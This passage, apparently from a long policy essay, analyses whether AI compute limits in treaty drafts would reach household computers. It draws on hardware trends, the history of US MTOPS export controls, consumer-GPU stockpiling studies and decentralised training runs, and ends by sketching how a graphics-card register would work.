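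TechRadar's *'GPU pricing to climb significantly' warns PC maker* reports rumours that the 5090's successor will arrive in 2028 and that Nvidia is diverting the 5090's chips to its professional AI cards. Nvidia says it has not discontinued the 5090. If the 2028 date is right, growth of 35% a year is too high for the next few years, and 20% or less is more plausible. At that rate, a fixed limit of 16 H100s would last for more than two decades.

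Home cards have also fallen well behind the best data-centre chips. According to Epoch AI, the top gaming card of 2018 had about 90% of the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's leading data-centre chip at the time, the V100. The 4090 had a third of the H100's speed in 2022, and the 5090 has a sixth of the speed of the B300, released in 2025. A limit tied to the speed of the leading data-centre chip would therefore have risen faster than the speed of home computers.

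### How fast the compute needed falls

Older estimates of algorithmic progress are mostly near or below a factor of three a year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) collect several in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition system, fell by 97.7% from 2012 to 2019, or a factor of about 1.7 a year. A later image-recognition study found that the compute requirement halved every nine months, or a factor of 2.5 a year. For language models, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price two years later. That is a factor of 3.2 a year, but cheaper hardware accounts for some of it, so using the whole figure for *a* would count hardware twice.

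Aaron Scher, lead author of the MIRI agreement, has argued for a much higher figure in his LessWrong post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability an earlier model already had. It can be faster than progress at the frontier because latecomers can copy methods that worked and train on the leading model's answers.

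The catch-up rate is the right one for a household limit, because the fear is that home machines will repeat what a data centre did a few years earlier. If Scher is right, a limit of 16 H100s, lowered to keep pace with that rate, would reach a gaming card in about a year, and no licensing office could be ready in time. His rate might not last under a halt to frontier development, because latecomers would have no new leading models to learn from. Deliberately slowing research, as Scher and colleagues propose, would also lower *a*, but cutting *a* from 3 to 1.7 would only delay the crossing from about three years to about five.

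It is unclear whether a regulator needs to lower the limit as fast as algorithms improve. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of greater efficiency, which includes both cheaper hardware and better algorithms. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given quality. The performance effect is that everyone, including the companies that already spend the most, can train a better model for the same money. A hobbyist may eventually be able to train a model as good as the one a leading company had years earlier, but by then the company has a better one.

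This lead gives society some time to prepare. The leading companies will usually find a dangerous ability first, and they can use their stronger models to build defences, such as tools that detect cyberattacks, before the ability spreads. The model holds each group's spending constant, but the largest developers have kept increasing theirs, which probably lengthens their lead.

Large developers' lead helps less where attack is easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that still cannot find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker model. They also describe performance ceilings, where extra compute stops being useful and smaller developers catch up. A regulator might reasonably let home computers gain only the abilities that defenders can handle, but a limit in FLOP/s cannot do this because the same card can do both kinds of work.

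### Training a model at home and running one

Home computers are still poorly suited to training large models. Running at 30% of its 210 TFLOP/s, an RTX 5090 would take five years to perform 10^22 FLOP, the reporting threshold in the treaty drafts, and about 5,000 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. Specialised models need far less compute. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the protein predictor AlphaFold took 10^20 FLOP to train, which the card could perform in 18 days.

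The crossing formula also gives a rough date for home training. Today, one card running for a year would fall short of 10^25 FLOP by a factor of about 5,000. If hardware improves by 35% a year and algorithmic efficiency triples each year (a = 3), the gap closes in about six years. Without algorithmic progress, it takes 28 years. Pilz and colleagues think GPT-4, released in 2023, was probably the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so a hobbyist might be able to train something comparable in the early 2030s. It would be about a decade behind the leading models of the time. This estimate also leaves out the card's small memory, which would make training harder.

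Households can, however, already run capable models that others have trained. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090 graphics card could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% in December 2024. LG's EXAONE 4.0, which is small enough to run on the card, scored 74% the following July. Epoch AI warns that developers may tune small models to particular tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer.

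The model size needed for a given level of performance has fallen quickly. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 as having 1.8 trillion weights and scoring 31% on the same test in June 2023. A year later, Google's Gemma 2 scored 36% with 27 billion weights and placed slightly above GPT-4 in a public ranking based on users' preferences. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examined more than 5,000 downloadable models and found that the size needed for a fixed average score had fallen about tenfold in a year. These findings concern running models and do not give a value of a for training, because developers often train small models on far more data. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, the amount of training data per weight in downloadable models has grown 3.1 times a year since 2022.

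Laptops show the same trend, and almost none of it came from better hardware. The top MacBook Pro had 128 GB of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026. Over those two years, according to a Hugging Face article, the score of the best model it could run rose from 10 to 47 on an index that combines several tests. That is a large improvement, but the index doesn't support the article's claim of more than two doublings of intelligence, because a score of 40 doesn't necessarily mean twice the intelligence of a score of 20. Much of the improvement came from storing weights in fewer bits and from designs that use only a small part of the model for each token. Another model, Qwen3.6 27B, scored 46 and takes up only 15 GB, so it would also fit on a gaming card.

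Home users depend on developers who publish their models' weights. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best downloadable models of any size have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, and by October the lag in hacking ability was 6–7 months. The largest downloadable models need more memory than most home computers have, but people can rent a data-centre chip by the hour, and a licence for home computers would not stop them. In one of Epoch AI's tests, a downloadable model called GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

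### Harms that already need little compute

Home computers became powerful enough for some kinds of harm years ago. Puri, a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated how much computing power criminals and propagandists would need for disinformation, targeted email fraud, voice-cloning scams and deepfakes. Puri started from real cases, including an automated campaign around the Brexit referendum and an email scam that cost companies millions of dollars, then divided each case into tasks, such as writing a post or generating an image, and measured the computation for each task on a V100. Puri also ran simulations that varied details such as model size and the length of a fake voicemail.

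A single V100 or an Apple M2 Ultra, a chip for desktop Macs, was enough for much of the estimated range in every campaign. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, exceeded even the upper estimates. The V100's 16-bit speed is about 120 TFLOP/s, and the best gaming card of 2018 came close to that. Any limit low enough to prevent these campaigns would therefore have to cover a great many old gaming PCs.

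Any speed limit low enough to block the harmful campaigns would also block a lot of useful work. Puri measured several ordinary tasks in the same way, including predicting protein structures for medical research, transcribing customer calls, detecting spam and recognising objects for self-driving cars. All of them took more compute than the campaigns.

The study shows that compute would not limit these campaigns, but not that they would succeed. Puri assumed models with fewer than 30 billion weights and acknowledges that nobody has fully proved such models good enough for every campaign, though one experiment found a model with 7 billion weights more politically persuasive than a human comparison group. These campaigns are also serious crimes rather than the catastrophes that the treaty drafts are meant to prevent. The results are a good argument against using a compute limit to fight fraud,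 but they do not establish how much compute a catastrophic model would need.

### Why the crossing could come late or never

The formula is based on the fastest machine a household can buy, but most households don't buy that machine. The RTX 5090 costs $7,300 or more, which most gamers can't afford, and if memory stays expensive, ordinary PCs could improve more slowly than the top card. Memory was already improving slowly in the data-centre chips that Del Sozzo and colleagues studied, with size and bandwidth doubling only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, less than half as often as 16-bit computing speed.

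The risk from large numbers of home computers working together depends more on their combined computing power than on the speed of the best one. Plan A estimates that this total will double only by the mid-2030s, which is reassuring, particularly compared with the growth of data centres. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Home computers are therefore becoming a smaller share of the world's computing power, even as each new one gets faster.

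A government could also raise the limit, as governments have done before when ordinary computers caught up. If the limit rises by a factor r each year, ln(g) in the formula becomes ln(g) − ln(r). If hardware improves by 35% a year and the limit rises by 20%, the RTX 5090's successors would take 37 years instead of 14 to reach a limit that starts at 16 H100s. If the limit rises as fast as the hardware improves, the successors never reach it.

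Keeping the limit fixed would exempt almost all home users for at least a decade, but it would provide less protection each year. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year (a = 3), 16 H100s could do in five years what takes nearly 3,900 today.

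## How earlier limits on fast computers fared

In 1991 the United States adopted a speed rating to decide which computers needed an export licence, and ordinary computers soon caught up with the limits. Officials repeatedly raised the limits to avoid controlling machines that millions of people were buying. These rules are the longest real test of a legal limit on computer speed, but they are an imperfect precedent for a household licence because they applied to exports, not to owning a computer at home.

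### The MTOPS limits

Until 2006 the rating was in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Chip makers calculated it for each processor, and computer makers for each complete machine. A computer with four 6,100-MTOPS processors was rated at about 24,000 MTOPS. The rating was a theoretical maximum that depended heavily on the processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory. Officials, academics and industry representatives who met in 1997 found that a computer's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two, according to *Export Controls* (2000) by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office.

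In 1992 any computer above 195 MTOPS needed an export licence, and in 1994 the limit rose to 1,500 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report to Congress by McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006). From 1996 the limit depended on the destination, with countries grouped into four tiers. Close allies in Tier 1 could buy freely. Tier 2 covered countries of little concern, and Tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Israel. Tier 4, which included Iran and Libya, could buy almost nothing. The table gives the speed, in MTOPS, above which an exporter needed a licence.

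| Date of rule or decision | Tier 2 | Tier 3, civilian buyers | Tier 3, military buyers | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 | Rapid technical advances |
| August 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 6,500 from January 2000 | Slower machines too common to control |
| March 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 12,500 from August 2000 | Continuing technical advances |
| October 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | Machines of 26,000 due in early 2001 |
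| January 2001 | Merged with Tier 1 | 85,000 | 85,000 | No meaningful standard for control |
| January 2002 | Merged with Tier 1 | 190,000 | 190,000 | New servers reaching 190,000 |

The limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 rose 27-fold in six years. In 2004, new desktop computers were rated at 6,000–12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. If the government had kept the 1996 limit of 7,000, many ordinary desktops would have exceeded it by then.

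Officials mostly justified the increases by pointing to the computers on sale and said much less about what a foreign army could do with them. A 1998 law required the president to report on every potential military use of computers between the old limit and the new one. GAO found that the August 2000 report covered only 22 of the 172 known military uses up to the new limit. It also criticized the increase to 190,000 as "analytically weak", as IT World Canada's *GAO* reported.

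The machines were also probably not always as hard to control as officials claimed. In its 1998 testimony *Export Controls*, GAO concluded that Tier 3 countries could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. American manufacturers reported losing no sales there to foreign competitors. The limits on complete machines might therefore have held longer, though a smuggler could still have bought one in an American shop.

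### The Power Mac G4 and the PlayStation 2

Apple used the export controls to advertise a home computer. On 31 August 1999, it announced the Power Mac G4 as the first personal computer with "supercomputer-level performance", which meant more than a billion floating-point operations a second (Apple, 1999). A television advertisement showed tanks surrounding the computer and called PCs with Intel's Pentium chip "harmless", according to Freethink's *When the Mac was a "munition"*. Apple also boasted that there were more than 50 countries to which it could not export the G4. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* repeats the claim that exports were banned.

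Most foreign buyers faced no ban. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), published four weeks before Apple's announcement, let civilian buyers in Tier 3 have computers of up to 12,300 MTOPS without a licence. For computers above 2,000 MTOPS, the exporter had to notify the government first and needed a licence only if a department objected within ten days. Military buyers needed a licence. The restriction Apple advertised was already due to end, because the same rule raised both the notice requirement and the military limit to 6,500 MTOPS from January 2000. After that, according to Tom's Hardware, Apple could export the G4 without restriction.

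Japan's controls on the PlayStation 2 came closer to affecting ordinary people. In April 2000 the trade ministry required a licence to export the console because parts of it could process images quickly enough to be useful in missile guidance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sony's High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*. The requirement applied to anyone exporting more than $472 worth of such goods. The console cost $376, so a traveller taking two abroad would have needed a licence. The maximum penalty for exporting without one was five years in prison or a fine of $18,900. Sony had already sold 1.4 million consoles in Japan, and their owners could keep and use them freely.

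The ministry gave way almost at once, and by 18 April it was simplifying the procedure (Hong, 2000, *Loosened Controls*). The trade minister explained that the console was "a general-purpose product", according to DVD Review's *Do they know what they want?*. That was just as true when the ministry imposed the controls, but people had since noticed how the controls applied to a popular toy.

### Many small computers in place of a large one

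Buyers could also get round a limit on single machines by linking several smaller ones. When the Tier 3 limit was 28,000 MTOPS, people had already built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that anyone could buy. GAO therefore called the controls ineffective. Its report pictured a cluster at a research centre in India, a Tier 3 country. Linking the computers added only 10–30% to their cost, and universities around the world taught the programming that clusters needed.

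Clusters could only partly replace purpose-built parallel computers. They reached at most about a third of the performance of the best ones, and running a cluster took a lot of skilled labour. Some problems also could not be split between machines. A Pentagon official was still concerned about specialised supercomputers that could solve such problems, and industry experts estimated that manufacturers sold about 300 of those a year. A licensing office could keep track of that many, so a much narrower control might have been worth keeping.

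GAO collected twelve ideas for repairing or replacing the system but did not judge whether they would work. One was to attach a monitor to each exported computer that would report back to the United States. Officials and industry representatives said the monitor would not reveal what the owner was using the computer for, and some officials warned that an unsupervised owner could tamper with it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, concluded in 2001 that no measure of performance was adequate and recommended ending the controls. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that defenders of MTOPS thought a flawed measure was better than none.

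### A new formula in 2006

The government kept the controls and changed the measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, in units called weighted teraflops:

adjusted peak performance = sum, over all processors, of (weight × trillions of 64-bit operations per second)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, the type in traditional supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers. It is 0.3 for all other processors, including those in ordinary PCs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) says the old formula had overrated machines built from ordinary processors.

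The guide's examples also show how the formula dealt with clusters. A server with four processors, each performing 0.0052 trillion operations a second, has this rating:

0.3 × 0.0052 × 4 = 0.00624 weighted teraflops

Connecting 256 of these servers by Ethernet, an ordinary office network, leaves the rating at 0.00624, because only the fastest server counts. A Cray XT3 supercomputer with the same number of equally fast processors has a rating of 1.6, 256 times as high, because Cray's special network links them. This made sense if the government wanted to regulate only what it could control, but it left clusters of ordinary machines unregulated. The MIRI treaty drafts instead count AI chips together whenever they are networked for a shared job.

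The formula is of little use for AI because it counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits. A chip that could do only 16-bit arithmetic would score zero, however fast it trained models. The government also kept raising the computer limit, in 2011 (Visual Compliance, *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*) and again in 2016 (Visual Compliance, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*).

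### AI chips since 2022

The United States returned to speed limits in October 2022, this time for AI chips going to China. The first rule covered chips that were fast and also exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its data-centre chips with slower connections. A year later the government dropped the connection test and set a limit of 4,800 TPP, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of its numbers. The new rule also covered slower data-centre chips if their performance per unit of area was high enough.

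The 2023 limit was low enough to include a gaming card. Nvidia's RTX 4090 does about 330 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives:

330 × 16 = 5,280 TPP

Nvidia then released the RTX 4090 D for China, with fewer working circuits and a TPP rating just below the 4,800 limit. The RTX 5090, at about 6,700 TPP, exceeds the limit.

American rules are less strict for these cards than for data-centre chips of similar speed. A gaming card above the limit can qualify for a licence exception because it is not designed or marketed for data centres. The procedure appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a wider set of rules that is now defunct. An exporter using the exception for China had to notify the government at least 25 days ahead, show how the manufacturer marketed the chip, and state whether it was going into a cluster.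 These requirements did not apply to people buying the same card in an American shop.

The government relaxed the rules for some data-centre chips on 15 January 2026. Until then it had presumed that it would refuse a licence to export them to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it considers each application on its merits if the chip is below 21,000 TPP and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 meets both conditions. So does the RTX 5090, which has less than a third of the permitted speed and bandwidth. The exporter must also meet several conditions on the sale:

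- American customers must have enough of the chip that exports will not delay their orders, and making chips for China must not use up factory capacity that they need.
- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The buyer must check its own customers and keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The application must also list remote users with links to any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.
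- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no faster than the exporter stated.

President Trump had announced in December 2025 that the government would also take a 25% fee on these sales, according to JD Supra.

Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that people who call Plan A's chip controls dystopian hardly noticed these conditions. This is a fair point about controls on industry, but the conditions apply to a small number of large sales, and the bureau expected only about 100 more licence applications a year. The public's silence about them is therefore weak evidence of how people would react to needing a licence for their own computers.

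### Could gaming cards replace data-centre chips?

The exception for consumer cards would be a serious gap if China could buy enough of them to build a supercomputer. IAPS examined this possibility by simulating an effort to stockpile them until 2035. The study predates GPT-5. It has three scenarios:

- In the baseline, Chinese buyers import cards legally but stay cautious enough not to provoke stricter controls. IAPS thought this likely if China struggled to make its own chips and American policy on gaming cards stayed much the same.
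- In the massive investment scenario, they import as many as they can and keep broad access to the market. IAPS considered this implausible, because the United States would probably react, and used it as an upper bound.
- In the improved enforcement scenario, they have less access to legal imports and have to smuggle some of the cards.

A well-funded buyer could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that to roughly a third. IAPS estimated that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times faster than consumer GPUs in 2025 and about five times faster in 2035. The stockpile would still be enough to reproduce GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with as much compute as IAPS expected GPT-5 to need, but not to keep up with the leading developers.

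The cards would be awkward to use in a data centre because many are the wrong shape and Nvidia's software licence forbids using them there. IAPS thought good engineers could manage these problems, and cited news reports of Chinese workshops rebuilding gaming cards with more memory. Whether anyone would make a major effort to use the cards depends mainly on China's own chips, which IAPS expected to be about as good as the best gaming cards. The stockpile would provide at most about a fifth as much compute as those chips.

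Price changes have since weakened the case for stockpiling gaming cards. IAPS estimated that a top gaming card cost less than a tenth as much as a data-centre GPU, which made it three to six times better value on paper. At late-2026 prices, an RTX 5090 costs about a fifth as much as an H100 and has 21–42% of its 16-bit speed, so it offers about one to two times the value. A buyer would also have to pay for the extra machines and electricity. However, the shortage may pass, and a government might want the cards enough to buy them anyway.

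Despite the risk, IAPS recommended keeping the distinction between data-centre and consumer chips for now, because chip designers can adjust a product to fall just below almost any technical limit and it knew of no definition that would prevent this. The A800 and the RTX 4090 D are examples of such products. IAPS wanted the government to eventually replace the distinction with a technical test. Until then, it wanted the government to refuse the exception to blacklisted companies and to any future gaming card highly suitable for large AI jobs. It also asked manufacturers to make the two types of chip more clearly different.

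A test based on marketing works reasonably well for exports because a manufacturer has to advertise its products and can lose its exception if it misleads the government. The test would be of little use in a household register because it would exempt every gaming card, even those used only to train models.

### Why the limits never reached households

Raising the limits was acceptable because their purpose was to keep rival countries behind the United States, and a rival could get faster computers and still be behind if American computers also improved. One idea in the GAO report would have made the increases automatic. Every six months, officials would identify the processors in mass production and set the limit at some multiple of the speed of one of them, so that ordinary computers would always be exempt. A government official objected that such a limit would not be based on national security,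 since it would rise with the market whether or not the faster machines were dangerous.

That objection is much stronger for a limit meant to prevent a dangerous AI model. Such a limit has to fall as algorithms improve, so raising it to spare gamers would defeat its purpose. Three decades of export controls do little to support the fear that a limit on computers must end in household licences, but they do not rule it out, because officials could always raise the export limits.

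Officials could also accept the danger, as they partly did with weapons. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a 958-MTOPS Cray supercomputer, which McLoughlin and Fergusson note was far slower than later mass-market chips. GAO suggested that the military might develop countermeasures to other countries' uses of faster computers. Such countermeasures would do little against the superintelligence that the treaty drafters fear.

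Exporters handled most of the paperwork, but the government struggled to check computers after a sale. In 1997 American officials found that a Sun Microsystems computer had reached a Chinese military research institute without a licence, and they got it back. China did not allow American officials to inspect exported computers until 1998. By January 2002 they were about 700 inspections behind, although some of those were for computers no longer fast enough to need one. Each increase in the limit made the work easier because older machines dropped out of the controls. Lowering a limit on home computers would bring in machines that people had already bought, and the government would have to find them without an exporter's records.

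## Many small machines used as one

A limit on the speed of each machine does not limit the total speed of the machines that share a job. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe how the company Pluralis Research trained a language model, Pluralis-8B, on roughly a hundred graphics cards connected over the internet. No card was as fast as an H100, but their combined rated speed was 39,749 TFLOP/s, which is equal to about 40 H100s and two and a half times the limit of 16 H100s in the treaty drafts.

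Device limits still have some effect, because home machines work poorly together. Recent methods have made the problem smaller without removing it.

### Why pooling home machines is slow

When several chips train one model, each usually processes different data and calculates how the weights should change. The chips then combine their changes so that their copies of the model don't diverge. In a data centre this happens several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

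A home connection is far too slow for that. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of a model with 671 billion weights, the size of DeepSeek-V3. For every update, each machine has to send and receive a 32-bit number per weight. At 60 megabits a second, a typical home upload speed, one update takes:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

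Training that model takes about 235,000 updates, which would mean roughly 5,000 years of waiting for data. The links between servers in a data centre carry tens of gigabytes a second, which is thousands of times faster.

Memory is another obstacle. Training usually needs about 16 bytes per weight, so Pluralis-8B, with 8.6 billion weights, would need about 138 GB. An RTX 5090 has 32 GB, so each machine can hold only a slice of the model and has to pass its results to a machine with the next slice. Without compression, each handover in Pluralis-8B would have involved 671 megabits of data, which would take more than three seconds to send over a 200-megabit-per-second connection.

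Home machines also join and leave during training. Standard training software stops the whole job if one machine disconnects, which is tolerable when one company owns all the machines and can restart them. Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. Outside machines left Pluralis 607 times in five weeks, though it had only about 60 of them at a time.

### What newer methods have changed

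The main improvement is to communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, each machine trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the copies are combined. This cuts communication by up to 500-fold with only a small loss of quality when there are few machines, but the loss grows as machines are added. Epoch AI reports that going from one machine to eight is equivalent to wasting a third of the compute, and extrapolates that 10,000 machines would need six times as much compute as a data centre for the same result.

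Machines can also send less data in each update. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports compressing updates more than 146-fold, so that participants spent only 70 seconds communicating for every 20 minutes of computing. An earlier run, INTELLECT-1, trained a model a seventh of the size but needed more than eight minutes of communication for every 38 minutes of computing.

Pluralis dealt with the memory problem by splitting its model into seven stages and designing it so that the machines had to pass on only a hundredth of the usual data. Machines with the same stage averaged 5% of their weights every 20 steps while training continued. For each unit of rated speed, the pool processed 63% as much text as a cluster of H100s.

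Some work hardly needs these methods. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Separate machines can produce the attempts, as more than 800 did for INTELLECT-2. Answering users' questions is even easier to divide among machines. Hazy Research's *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025) proposes that the United States use its millions of idle laptops for this.

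### The largest runs so far

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two developments. Large companies may link their own distant data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* illustrates this with a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites. Communities may instead pool their machines over the internet, which is the only one of the two that could involve households.

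The table lists the main training runs carried out over the internet. The totals for Consilience and Covenant-72B come from a standard rule of thumb, 6 × weights × tokens of training text. The last column assumes that a frontier run takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about a thousand times the largest run in the table, close to the gap Epoch AI found in late 2025.

| Run | Weights | Total FLOP | Hardware | Share of a frontier run |
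|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s | 0.01% |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved contributors' machines | 0.06% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 17 groups of at least eight B200s | 0.1% |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | About 100 gaming, workstation and data-centre cards | 0.006% |

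Frontier runs have been growing about fivefold a year, so the shares are probably smaller by now.

Anyone could join the largest run, Covenant-72B, but few households would have had the hardware. Each participant used eight B200s, Nvidia data-centre chips that together are faster than 16 H100s, so each would have exceeded the treaty drafts' limit alone. The finished model was about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored 67% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and Llama 2 70B scored 66%. The version of Consilience that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24%, no better than guessing among four options, so a large total in FLOP does not guarantee a capable model.

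Pluralis-8B came closer to using home hardware, but still relied partly on data-centre equipment. Avraham and colleagues describe the contributors' hardware as mostly consumer GPUs, and 55% of the contributing machines had an RTX 4090 or 5090. But by late June those two cards made up only about 40% of the outside machines online, and the most common card was the L40S, which is designed for data centres. Half the contributors' machines had at least 504 GB of RAM, far more than a gaming PC, so many were probably servers. Pluralis also supplied 44 machines of its own, which handled the first and last stages of the model without outside help.

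Volunteers have trained smaller models on consumer hardware. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes one such run, which took 22 days. The same training would have taken more than three months on eight V100s, which together are about as fast as one H100.

### How far pooling could grow

The compute used in decentralised training runs grew about 600,000-fold between 2020 and late 2025, or roughly 20-fold a year. If that continued and frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks a frontier-sized run over the internet is probably technically feasible but doubts that anyone will gather enough machines this decade. Covenant-72B used less than twice as much compute as Consilience, which also suggests that 20-fold annual growth may be hard to sustain.

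Epoch AI bases its upper limits on two older networks. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Running at that speed for 100 days would provide about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train GPT-4. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could pay for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

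Both comparisons make pooling consumer computers to train AI look easier than it is. Folding@home's computers worked on separate tasks and did not have to exchange updates constantly. Bitcoin miners earn money for their work, and their specialised chips cannot train AI. Pluralis-8B attracted much less interest, with 612 internet addresses trying to join, although the company never admitted more than about 60 machines at once.

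### How many phones and computers a frontier model would need

Plan A's estimate of 5–10% of the world's phones and computers appears on Astral Codex Ten without the calculation behind it, which can be reconstructed roughly:

devices needed = total FLOP ÷ (seconds × speed of each device × share of that speed achieved × share of the time available)

The following assumptions are reasonable, though none is precise:

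- The run takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP and must finish in 100 days.
- There are 8 billion phones and computers in use.
- Each has a speed of 1.2 TFLOP/s. This was the average in Folding@home, which had 2 million devices according to Gensyn's *GPT@home*.
- Each achieves 22% of that speed, as the Pluralis-8B pool did.
- Each is available half the time.

5 × 10^26 ÷ (8.64 × 10^6 × 1.2 × 10^12 × 0.22 × 0.5) ≈ 440 million devices

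That is 5.5% of the total, within Plan A's range. The next table changes some of the assumptions.

| Case | Devices for a frontier model | Devices for a model needing 100 times less compute |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions above | 440 million (5.5%) | 4.4 million (0.055%) |
| Sixfold loss from using many machines | 2.6 billion (33%) | 26 million (0.33%) |
| RTX 5090 cards only, without that loss | 2.5 million | 25,000 |

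Plan A's figure is therefore plausible for average devices. It may be too low, because the sixfold loss was extrapolated to only 10,000 machines. Nobody knows how well training would work on hundreds of millions, and most phones have too little memory to be much use. But the figure overstates the difficulty for somebody with access to fast gaming cards, such as the well-funded stockpiler in the IAPS study.

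The estimate is much less reassuring for a model that needs 100 times less compute. A pool with slightly more than twice as many devices as Folding@home had would be enough, if it avoided the sixfold loss. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, it will fall a hundredfold in a little over four years. A large volunteer network could then train a model as capable as today's frontier model, without the rise in production that Plan A is meant to detect.

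### Limiting groups of machines

One answer is to count machines together when they work on the same job, as the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does. If the cards in the Pluralis-8B pool counted as AI chips, the pool would be over the limit and the owners would have to move their cards into a monitored facility. In practice, this rule would ban large pools of home machines.

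An authority enforcing the rule against households would have to know which machines were working together, how fast each one was, and when their combined speed passed the limit. A register of owners could supply only the individual speeds. Membership of the Pluralis-8B pool changed daily, and someone who lent it one card would have had a small, apparently exempt machine at home.

An authority could avoid much of this by regulating the organisers. Pluralis decided which machines to admit, checked their hardware and kept records of who contributed. The law could therefore require the company to report large pools, and households that never joined one would not have to report anything. This works only if the authority can identify an organiser and enforce the law against it. Otherwise, it would have to monitor what people's machines were doing.

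The draft treaty's training thresholds also apply to pools of machines, since they count the total computation wherever it happens. Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B would both have had to be reported in advance, but neither reached the 10^24 FLOP at which the treaty bans training. An authority would need to know the size of the whole job, which the organiser could estimate but an individual participant might not know.

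### Restricting research

The draft treaty would also restrict research into "distributed or decentralized training methods" and methods designed for consumer hardware. This would require much less information about home machines but much more about researchers. Each country would set up an agency to stay in contact with people in related fields and penalise banned research. The international agency could interview researchers, monitor their jobs and whereabouts, and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

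Such a restriction might come too late to keep pools small, because Pluralis has already published its code and Epoch AI thinks that combining existing techniques could support much larger runs. It would still help by keeping pools inefficient, so that organisers would have to find more machines. But it would also affect ordinary data centres. Google DeepMind and Meta study decentralised training partly because it can help them reuse older chips and cope with failures.

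The privacy of home users would depend on how strictly governments enforced the draft treaty's research restrictions. Unlike the treaty's training rules, these have no minimum size, so a small experiment with a new way of linking gaming PCs could be illegal. To detect it, an authority would have to know what the owner was trying to find out, which it could not learn from the speed of the computers or the size of the job.

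## How a register or licence for home computers would work

A law could require people to register any graphics card rated above 4,800 TPP, the limit in American export rules, and to hold a licence to own one. It would cover the RTX 5090, which is rated at about 6,700 TPP. No government has such a law, but the rules for guns, drones and data-centre chips give a fair idea of how one would work.

### One graphics card from shop to scrapyard

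| Event | Who does what | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A new model goes on sale | The manufacturer reports its speed, and a licensing office decides whether the law covers it | Manufacturers design cards that fall just below the limit |
| Somebody buys one | The shop checks the buyer's identity and sends the office the serial number | The buyer uses a friend's name or orders from a foreign website |
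| The buyer applies for a licence | The office checks the applicant and grants or refuses the licence | The office has little evidence of who would misuse a graphics card |
| The owner sells it | Seller and buyer both report the sale | They agree on cash and report nothing |
| The card breaks under warranty | The manufacturer reports the replacement's serial number | An independent workshop moves the chip to another circuit board |
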